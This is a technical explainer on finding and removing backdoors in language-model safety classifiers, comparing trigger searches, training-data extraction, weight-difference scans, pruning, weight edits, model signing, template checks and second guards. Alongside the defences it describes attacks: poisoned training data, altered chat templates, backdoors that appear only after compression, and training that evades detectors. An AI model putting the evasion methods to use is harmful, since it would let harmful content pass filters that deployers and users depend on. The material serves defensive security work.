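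The search rewards any string that produces the desired answer. A language model usually has many such strings, and the search objective does not favour the one an attacker planted. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current string, and a trigger may have no effect until most of it is in place. A second version of the search, which also pushed the model's internal state away from refusal, produced more effective jailbreaks but no triggers.

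These objectives do not fit the labelling task. A guard's deployer would instead search for a string that raises the probability of "safe". The search would probably find one, since guards without backdoors also have weaknesses, so finding one would not by itself show whether anyone had tampered with the guard.

### What the curvature measure adds

Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for an internal difference between jailbreaks and planted triggers. They began with a number B, which measures how strongly the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusal. B depends on both the weights θ and the input x. They then calculated

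M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of each weight on B. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate string c, they compared the value with and without the string:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

The hypothesis was that a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves the usual mechanism running, whereas a planted trigger bypasses that mechanism, which lowers ρ. In a purely linear guard, M is the same for every input and ρ is always 1, so the measure can only help with models that have learned a nonlinear function.

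Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the earlier post, Hughes and colleagues report that a version of this scan recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while gradient search never did.

The researchers defined B for refusal, tone and attitude to the famous person, but not for safe and unsafe labels. The obvious equivalent for a guard is the difference between its scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Nobody has yet shown that planted triggers lower ρ for that difference.

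An attacker can also try to leave fewer traces inside the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their internal activity on clean inputs close to that of the original model. The backdoor that changes tone still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models. The constraint reduced the success rate of the backdoor against refusal from 39% to about 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost roughly half their general ability. These experiments again did not include the labelling task.

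### Does a defender have to know the attacker's aim?

In their post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. They argue first that ordinary models are full of conditional behaviour. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes everything a model writes, much as a trigger does, and only a judgement about harm separates the two. A search for any string that changes behaviour would therefore return countless harmless ones. Second, they argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does has nothing to look for.

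The first reason is convincing, but the second is too strong. A backdoor can leave traces in the weights and in what the model has memorised. Two methods described below, though limited, use those traces to find some backdoors without knowing the attacker's aim.

Even if the whole argument holds, a guard's deployer is still well placed to look for a backdoor, because a guard has few ways to go wrong. It can label harmful text safe or harmless text unsafe. The deployer can use harmful prompts to search for strings that cause the first error, and harmless prompts to search for strings that cause the second.

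The one-word answer also helps because checking for the word "safe" is exact and takes almost no time, whereas scoring a chat model's reply for harm or tone usually requires a second model, which makes mistakes and takes more computation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that older methods of reconstructing triggers may work well on classifiers with few possible outputs but struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A guard built from a language model has the large input vocabulary but only two labels that matter.

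Some strings rightly change a label because they change the meaning of the request. For example, a question about killing something becomes harmless if the next words show that it concerns a computer process. The deployer therefore has to read the candidates that changed the label and set aside those that also changed the meaning. This is much easier when the candidate is a word unrelated to the request.

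Knowing what action a backdoor causes is less helpful for finding its trigger when the trigger is a broad idea. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the backdoored action and tried to work out from a model's internal state which circumstances would set it off. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Extracting memorised training examples

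Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger by getting the model to output its own training data. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it generate text under 510 different settings for choosing each token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. In five groups of models with a fixed planted answer, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained that answer.

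The scanner then collects the strings that recur in these outputs and scores each one as a possible trigger, based on three signs. When a real trigger comes before a question, the model's attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger are low. The model's next words also become more predictable, and they differ from what it would otherwise have written. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring candidates changes the model's answers.

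The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed answer, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It found candidates without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the final test used a different measure for insecure code than for fixed answers.

The conditions favoured memorisation. In the fixed-answer experiments, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger. The attacks on guards described earlier used far smaller shares, and the poisoned examples that Huang and colleagues planted did not contain the trigger.

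Trigger topics are also harder to extract than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an extraction test on a model with a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm for a popular fiction series. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the series, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

### Would the scanner work on a one-word guard?

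Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that this scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. A guard's "safe" is a fixed response, but several steps of the method assume a model that writes longer answers.

The first difficulty is getting text out of the guard. A model learns to reproduce prompts if its training loss covers the words of the prompt. If a developer computes the loss only on the final label, training does much less to make the guard memorise a trigger in the prompt. Guards built on models like BERT do not generate text at all.

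The scoring would also need changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose open-ended questions for this step because a drop in unpredictability is easiest to see when many answers are possible. A guard's answer is already predictable. If a trigger moves the probability of "unsafe" from 95% to 2%, the verdict reverses, but the entropy, a measure of unpredictability, falls only from 0.29 to 0.14 bits. The scoring formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop after one or two tokens. Many guards always stop that early, so the penalty would not help to rank candidates. If a guard adds a category of harm after "unsafe" and nothing after "safe", the penalty would count against the real trigger.

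The choice of test questions matters most. The scanner's standard questions are harmless, so a guard labels them safe with or without the trigger. The scanner's final step checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers more alike, so a set of only harmful prompts would fail there. The guard would answer "unsafe" every time without the trigger and "safe" every time with it, so its answers would be equally uniform in both cases. A mixture of harmful and harmless prompts would reveal the change, but counting how many harmful prompts the guard misses when the candidate is added would be simpler.

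For guards that can write text, a deployer could therefore keep the extraction step and test the recurring strings directly on harmful prompts. Testing even a few thousand strings would take far fewer queries than searching all pairs of tokens. This combination is plausible but untested. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) trains a poisoned language model to state its own trigger. This related method would also need a guard that can do more than give a verdict.

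### Reading the trigger from the weights

A suspicious file can also be compared with the base model it came from. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most. For each token k, the method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x(k) is the internal signal that the token normally sends into that matrix. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed how the model reads that token.

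Taken alone, σ is a poor guide, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with a handful of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − average σ(k) in clean comparisons) / standard deviation of σ(k) in clean comparisons

The linear guard shows why comparison with clean guards helps. Training changes two of its weights a lot, to +6 for harmful content and −7 for the planted mark. Every clean guard also gives harmful content a large weight, but only the corrupted guard gives one to the mark.

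For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger. The method did not run the suspect model or use any knowledge of the planted behaviour. About five clean fine-tunes were enough, and they did not have to be for the same task, which would make the method easier to use on a guard whose training data is secret.

However, the experiments only tested models with at most 0.5 billion parameters, on questions about capital cities where the trigger made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Many guards are larger than that, and Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing). A trigger topic spread over many words also might not make any single token stand out.

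An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the attacker's training that discouraged high scores for the trigger. The method then failed on both backdoors at every penalty strength, while the attack still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, but another token had a higher score overall. Reporting the top token from each place would have revealed the trigger in these models, though nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause. A different attack, which kept the early layers free of the backdoor and filled them with unrelated changes, defeated the method on all 16 models tested.

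### Triggers that the attacker did not plant

A backdoor often responds to more than its intended trigger. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed this with image classifiers whose trigger was a small patch on the picture. The researchers smoothed each classifier by averaging its output over copies of an image that had noise added and then removed. They then computed large changes to the image that would alter its label. The changed images contained odd patches of colour, and a person picked out one of these patches and used it as a new trigger.

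On one five-class classifier, the best substitute trigger worked 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the planted trigger. Substitutes made in the same way had little effect on clean classifiers. In a small study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the method to sort classifiers into clean and poisoned, and were right 89% of the time. Five others, who saw maps of which pixels mattered, were right 52% of the time.

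Sun and colleagues showed that anyone who has a classifier poisoned with a patch trigger can find a trigger that works, and they conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor. That conclusion does not hold in general, since they did not test subtler triggers and a signature-based backdoor has no easy substitutes for its trigger. For a deployer, the patch-trigger result means that people other than the attacker may also exploit a poisoned classifier, and that a search can succeed without finding the exact trigger.

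Language models show the same pattern. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that words other than the planted trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random parts of a five-token trigger. On the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while a Phi model required a closer match. The researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, which would make this kind of search harder.

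### Removing a backdoor by pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller. It could also remove a backdoor if the planted behaviour depends on a few components and general ability is spread over many. Hughes and colleagues pruned all their backdoored models, but report results only for the backdoors that target refusal or change tone, not for the safety classifiers. They deleted 10%, 50% or 90% of various components and measured general ability with MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

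Deleting half the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the refusal backdoor's success rate from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. In both cases, the models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Removing half of all individual weights cut the backdoor's success rate to 2%, but the MMLU score fell to 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

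The tone backdoor was more resistant to pruning. At 50% pruning, its success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Pruning at 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, higher than before pruning, but the models could no longer answer the questions.

A guard that loses a quarter of its ability would miss more harmful text and block more harmless text, so even the better of these results is a poor trade-off. The starting rate was 21%, so many of the refusal backdoors in this test were weak to begin with.

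### Editing the weights once the trigger is known

A defender who has found the trigger can target the backdoor more precisely. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger and take the average difference as the backdoor's direction, b. They then change the weights so that the edited layers no longer write anything in that direction.

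Removing b completely made models more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlapped with directions that the models use for refusal. The researchers therefore collected those refusal directions in a matrix R and removed the backdoor using only the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − RRᵀb

new W = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

After this change, the layer's output has no component along b, while its components along the refusal directions stay the same. A further correction deals with small shifts caused by edits to earlier layers.

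The table gives average attack success rates over six backdoors.

| Repair | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Weight edit by Kim and colleagues | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data with the trigger added | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW, which fine-tunes for consistency between layers | 5.0% | 63.3% |
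| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | 37.6% | 27.8% |

The edit reduced the models' general ability by less than 1% on average. CROW also did well on Gemma, but it reduced the model's ability by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points. The comparison is uneven because the edit requires knowing the trigger. Among the methods in the first, third and last rows of repairs by fine-tuning, only fine-tuning with the trigger added also requires this.

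All six backdoors affected generated text, and the edit might work less well on a guard. It did worst when the planted behaviour was a refusal, with 15.5% of attacks still succeeding in one case, because removing that behaviour conflicted with preserving refusal. A similar conflict arises in a guard, because the backdoor makes harmful text look safe inside the network, and the guard uses the distinction between safe and harmful for every other decision. If the planted direction lies almost entirely within that distinction, u is close to zero, and the edit either becomes very large or has almost no effect.

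### Simpler repairs for a known trigger

A deployer who knows the trigger could retrain the guard on correctly labelled prompts that contain it. In the linear guard, almost all of the correction would come from the harmful prompts. A harmless text with the mark scores −10, so the guard is already nearly certain that it is safe, and training on it changes almost nothing. A harmful text with the mark scores −4, which gives a 2% probability of being unsafe, so training on it with the label "unsafe" pushes the mark's weight up almost as strongly as possible.

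This may explain an uneven result in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. Fine-tuning on general prompts with the trigger added nearly eliminated the backdoors that produced insults or refusals. But a backdoor that inserts a secret key into code still worked between 84% and 92% of the time, probably because few of the prompts asked for code. Anyone deploying a guard should therefore add the trigger to many kinds of harmful prompts.

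Deleting the trigger from incoming prompts requires no training. On six small backdoored models, Khilar compared this with a weight edit. Deleting one recovered token cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%, while the edit cut it to 10%. Deleting the token left accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged, and the edit lowered it slightly. On a larger set of models, attacks still succeeded 99% of the time after one round of fine-tuning on clean data.

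Deleting the trigger from every prompt works better when it is a rare word, because removing a common word could change what the user is asking. Deletion also fails against paraphrases, which activated the topic-like backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted in Llama Guard 4. Most deployers who confirm a trigger would be safer replacing the guard, because none of these experiments tested whether a repaired guard contained a second trigger.

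## Checks a deployer can make

A deployer can compare a downloaded guard model with its developer's original, which can rule out tampering by anyone who handled the file after its release. This is usually easier than searching for a trigger, which requires finding the string or topic that an attacker chose.

Suppose a deployer wants to run Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on a small machine. The original weights are about 15 GB, according to PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files*. The deployer finds a 4.92 GB compressed copy on Hugging Face, GuardwallAI's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, which did not come from Meta. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with this copy, but neither file list includes a signature.

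### Comparing hashes and signatures

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Hugging Face displays hashes for large files, including *granite-guardian-hap-125m / model.safetensors*, the weights of a small IBM guard model.

Meta's hashes can't verify the compressed copy, because compression produces a different file. A hash on the copy's own page shows only that the download is complete, since the hub would calculate a new hash for a tampered upload. The deployer should still record it, because if the hash later changes, someone has replaced the file.

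A signature adds the publisher's identity. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that covers a whole release at once:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
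3. The deployer checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that it belongs to the expected publisher.
4. The deployer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

In IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, for example, an 11.1 kB signature file accompanies 17.6 GB of weights, configuration files and a chat template. The signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that works when publishers sign only the weights but fails when they sign the whole release and deployers verify it before use. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so one signature on the file would protect both.

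A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. An attacker can validly sign a corrupted guard with his own key, so the deployer has to check who signed it. But if a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data, their signature on the resulting guard is still valid.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three claims that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim identifies the exact files, a provenance claim records how the publisher made them and from what inputs, and a property claim might give a test score. A provenance claim could name the training datasets, but it would not show that they were clean. If someone later found that one of those datasets was poisoned, deployers could use provenance claims to identify the guards trained on it.

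CoSAI also says anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model should sign the new version. For the compressed copy of Llama Guard 3, the deployer would need a signature from the person who compressed it, a record linking the copy to Meta's release, and a reason to trust that person.

### Signing and data records in 2026

Several large publishers now sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, as it explains in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). IBM began signing its Granite checkpoints with version 4.0, but *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as experimental and warns that updates may break existing checks.

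Model hubs have been slower to adopt signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle hub that automatically signs each model at upload, using the uploader's account identity. It also records each signature in a public log, where a company could spot one it had not authorised. This would help a deployer tell Meta's account from an impostor's, but a stranger who uploaded a compressed copy of a model would also get a valid signature, in the stranger's own name.

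According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an upload marked "verified" has a signature that the hub has checked against a key in the user's account. The mark does not show that the file matches the original developer's model. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) reports two changes that help a little. Since June, publishers have been able to upload from automated build systems without storing a secret access token there, so intruders have no stored token to steal. A filter added in May hides compressed and fine-tuned versions, making originals easier to find.

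These schemes still mostly don't cover the compressed files that most people run. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of how they were built.

Developers may not check a model's signature even when it has one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. Careful developers would probably avoid flagged models, so this sample may exaggerate how rare such checks are.

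Records of training data are less developed than signatures. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the details they hoped to add to the standard. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the GitHub contributor ralphbean, distinguishes the signature from a record of how the publisher built the model and from an inventory that includes its training datasets. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* cover only who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since.

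### Reading the template and configuration

A deployer can also extract the chat template from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the developer's, which takes a few minutes. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Their backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, so it is easy to miss when reading the template alone but obvious in a comparison.

Comparing the template with the original can reveal changes that running the guard on ordinary prompts cannot, because an altered template produces exactly the same text as the original until the trigger appears. If no original is available, the deployer can check the template for code that searches the user's message for particular words and then adds an instruction. An attacker can disguise this code, for example by storing the trigger in encoded form.

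Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparing templates would work across a whole hub, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. A deployer with one guard has only a few differences to read, and can use the developer's template if any are unclear.

The configuration deserves the same attention if it makes the loading program run the publisher's code. Refusing to run that code blocks the kind of backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built into a model's architecture. Neither check reveals anything about the weights.

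### Rebuilding the compressed copy

To check the weights, the deployer can download Meta's original, compress it in the same way and compare the results. If every weight matches, the third party changed nothing in the weights.

An exact match requires the same software version and settings. *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B GGUF Models*, the page for a compressed copy of another guard, gives the version of the compression program and describes a custom recipe that stores some important layers at higher precision. Someone who rebuilt that guard with the standard settings would get different weights even if nobody had tampered with the copy.

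A deployer who doesn't know the recipe can still compare individual weights. If the compressed format stores values in steps of size Δ and rounds to the nearest, an honest copy satisfies

|compressed weight − original weight| ≤ Δ/2

Suppose the original linear guard described earlier gives some rare mark a weight of 0, and the copy, rounded to whole numbers, gives it −7. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a weight by at most 0.5. An attacker could make larger changes pass this check by choosing coarser rounding steps, so the deployer should check the step sizes too. Because some compression methods don't always round to the nearest value, a failed check is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove tampering.

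A deployer who has rebuilt the copy has little reason to use the third party's file. Running the rebuilt version with Meta's template avoids relying on the third party, so the deployer doesn't need to compare the two files.

Rebuilding cannot remove a backdoor that was already in the original. It would also reproduce a backdoor that the original publisher designed to appear only after compression.

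### Running both copies on the same prompts

A deployer can compare the labels from the full-precision classifier with those from its compressed version, which can reveal a backdoor that appears only after compression. This comparison also works when the deployer cannot reproduce a third party's compression recipe.

A compressed copy of a classifier can label some inputs differently from the original even if no one has tampered with it. *Llama-Guard-3-8B GGUF Models*, a page offering several compressed versions of the guard, warns of low accuracy in the smallest. The deployer therefore has to check which labels change, and whether they change from unsafe to safe or from safe to unsafe.

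Suppose compression alone changes 1% of labels and the deployer tests 10,000 harmful prompts. If the trigger is a topic that appears in 1% of them, 100 prompts contain it. The original classifier flags about 95 of these, and a backdoored copy with a 95% attack success rate labels about 90 of those 95 safe. Compression alone would change about one label among the 100. The total number of disagreements would rise from about 100 to 190, but the cluster on one topic, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", would be much more noticeable than the increase in the total.

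The prompts have to be harmful, as in a trigger search. They are unlikely to contain a rare trigger string by chance, but the deployer could add candidate strings. Comparing against the original also helps in such a search, because a string that gets harmful prompts past only the compressed copy is probably not an ordinary jailbreak.

Some redistributors already test the models they compress. In *Antares-1B GGUF*, mattjoyce compressed a model that looks for security flaws in code and measured detection and false alarms for all nine versions on 499 tasks. Similar figures for safety classifiers would show how much disagreement to expect between a classifier and its compressed version when no one has tampered with it.

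If the developer trained on poisoned data, both copies contain the backdoor and give the same wrong labels, so comparing them reveals nothing.

### Monitoring what the guard passes

Once the guard is in use, the deployer can look for harmful answers to prompts that the guard passed. This can expose a backdoor from any source, but only after an attacker has used it.

If reviewers read a random 1% of the conversations that the guard passes, the chance that they see at least one of k successful attacks is

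1 − 0.99ᵏ

They would need 69 attacks for a 50% chance and about 300 for a 95% chance. A separate response guard can check every answer, so people need to read only those it flags.

When reviewers find a harmful prompt that the guard passed, they can remove parts of it and see whether the label changes. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, automate this for language models in general. Their program hides random sets of words, measures how far each change shifts the model's output, and looks for a set with an unusually large effect. For a guard, a simple version of the measure is

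shift = (probability of "unsafe" with words hidden − original probability of "unsafe")²

The linear guard assigns harmful text with the planted mark a 2% probability of being unsafe. Hiding the mark raises this to 95%, a shift of 0.87. Hiding the harmful words lowers it to nearly zero, a shift of less than 0.001. The mark stands out because hiding it causes a much larger shift.

Words that aren't part of a trigger can stand out too, if hiding them changes the request. Lin and colleagues also note that hiding part of a trigger may have no effect if the trigger is redundant or spread across the prompt. With a signature-based trigger, changing any word of the signed request invalidates the signature, so every version would have a large shift and none would stand out. The repeated change of label would still be a strong warning.

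The method needs the model's internal scores, which a deployer can read from a downloaded guard but often not from a hosted one. Each hidden set also requires another run of the guard, so using the method only on suspicious prompts may save compute.

### Adding a second guard

A second guard can stop triggered prompts that the downloaded guard passes, even if nobody knows that a backdoor exists. Suppose the downloaded guard misses 95% of harmful inputs with the trigger and the second guard misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

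0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

The drawback depends on how the deployer combines the two verdicts. The table assumes that each guard also flags 5% of harmless inputs, again independently of the other.

| Rule | Triggered harmful inputs that pass | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Use the downloaded guard alone | 95% | 5% |
| Block if either guard flags the input | 4.75% | 9.75% |
| Block only if both guards flag the input | 95.25% | 0.25% |

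Blocking a prompt when either guard flags it nearly doubles the false positives, from 5,000 to 9,750 per 100,000 harmless prompts. Blocking only when both guards flag it would stop fewer harmless prompts but leave the backdoor fully effective. The deployer could also send every prompt on which the guards disagree to human reviewers, who would have to read about 9,500 of every 100,000 harmless prompts.

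Some overlap between the guards' errors does little damage. If the second guard misses 5% of triggered inputs, no more than 5% can get past both, however closely the errors coincide. The protection fails when the trigger also works on the second guard. If it misses 95% as well, independent errors would let through

0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

and even the most favourable overlap would let through 90%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the guards share the backdoor, the expected share is 0.9 × 4.75% + 0.1 × 90.25% = 13.3%, and most of that comes from the unlikely case.

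Two guards built on the same base model might both inherit a backdoor from it. Pairing guards from different families protects against a backdoor in one base model, and a deployer can check which model each guard was built on. DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes that guard as a reduced version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuned for safety classification. IBM fine-tuned *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* from its own Granite model, and Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen3, according to QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard Gen 0.6B GGUF*.

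Using two guards with different base models does not help if both developers trained on the same poisoned dataset or took labels from the same corrupted model, or if one dishonest redistributor compressed both guards. The safest second guard differs from the first in developer, base model, training data and download source, although deployers often cannot find out what data a developer used.

The trigger may also disguise harmful text well enough to fool a guard without a backdoor. Tong and colleagues tested an unpoisoned guard that missed 45% of triggered harmful inputs. If a second guard missed the same share, about 43% of these inputs would get past both guards. Guards with similar weaknesses also tend to block similar harmless prompts by mistake, so adding a guard that causes few extra false alarms may provide little extra protection.

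### What only the guard's developer can do

A developer has the training data and can search it for poisoned examples. Reading a random sample of labels is a weak check when few examples are poisoned. If 60 of the 584,575 responses in HaloGuard 2.0's training data were mislabelled, a random sample of 5,000 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

A better audit is to run an unrelated guard over every example labelled safe and have people read the ones it flags. If 400,000 harmless examples and 60 poisoned ones were labelled safe, and the guard wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless examples and missed 5% of the poisoned ones, reviewers would read about 20,000 harmless examples and 57 poisoned ones. This audit would not expose clean-label poison, because those examples are already labelled correctly.

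The developer can also look for words that appear only in safe examples. Suppose three quarters of the examples are safe and labels are unrelated to individual words. A word that occurs in 25 examples would appear only in safe ones with probability 0.75²⁵, or about 0.08%. Among 100,000 such words, about 75 would do so by chance, which would make a planted trigger hard to pick out. For a word in 60 examples, the probability falls to about 3 in 100 million, so even one chance match would be unlikely. In real data, many ordinary words appear mostly in safe text, so the developer would still have candidates to review.

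A limit on how many examples each source can supply has to apply to people or organisations rather than to accounts, since an attacker could open several accounts. It also has to count the training examples that result from any processing of a submission. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, one submitted jailbreak became three or four training examples, so a limit on submissions would allow several times that number of examples. Recording each example's source also lets the developer remove a suspicious contributor's data and retrain.

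Developers could spare deployers much of this work by publishing and signing compressed versions of their models themselves. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the signature again just before loading the model.

### Which checks cover which attacks

Monitoring can reveal any of these attacks after someone has used the backdoor, so the table compares the other checks.

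| Attack route | Developer's signature on these exact files | Template and configuration | Rebuilding from the original | Comparing copies on the same prompts | Second guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party alters the template | Detects it if the signature covers the template | Detects it | Removes it if the deployer uses the original template | Detects it only if a prompt contains the trigger | Limits the damage |
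| Third party alters the weights | Detects it | Misses it | Removes it | Detects it only if a prompt contains the trigger | Limits the damage |
| Third party adds code to the model | Detects it if the signature covers the code | Detects it if the deployer reads or refuses the code | Removes it if the deployer uses standard code | Detects it only if a prompt contains the trigger | Limits the damage |
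| Original publisher hides a backdoor that appears after compression | Misses it | Misses it | Reproduces it | Detects it only if a prompt contains the trigger | Limits the damage |
| Attacker poisons the guard's training data | Misses it | Misses it | Reproduces it | Misses it | Limits the damage unless both guards learned from the poisoned data |
| Attacker corrupts the base model before the guard's training | Misses it | Misses it | Reproduces it | Misses it | Limits the damage unless both guards share the base model |
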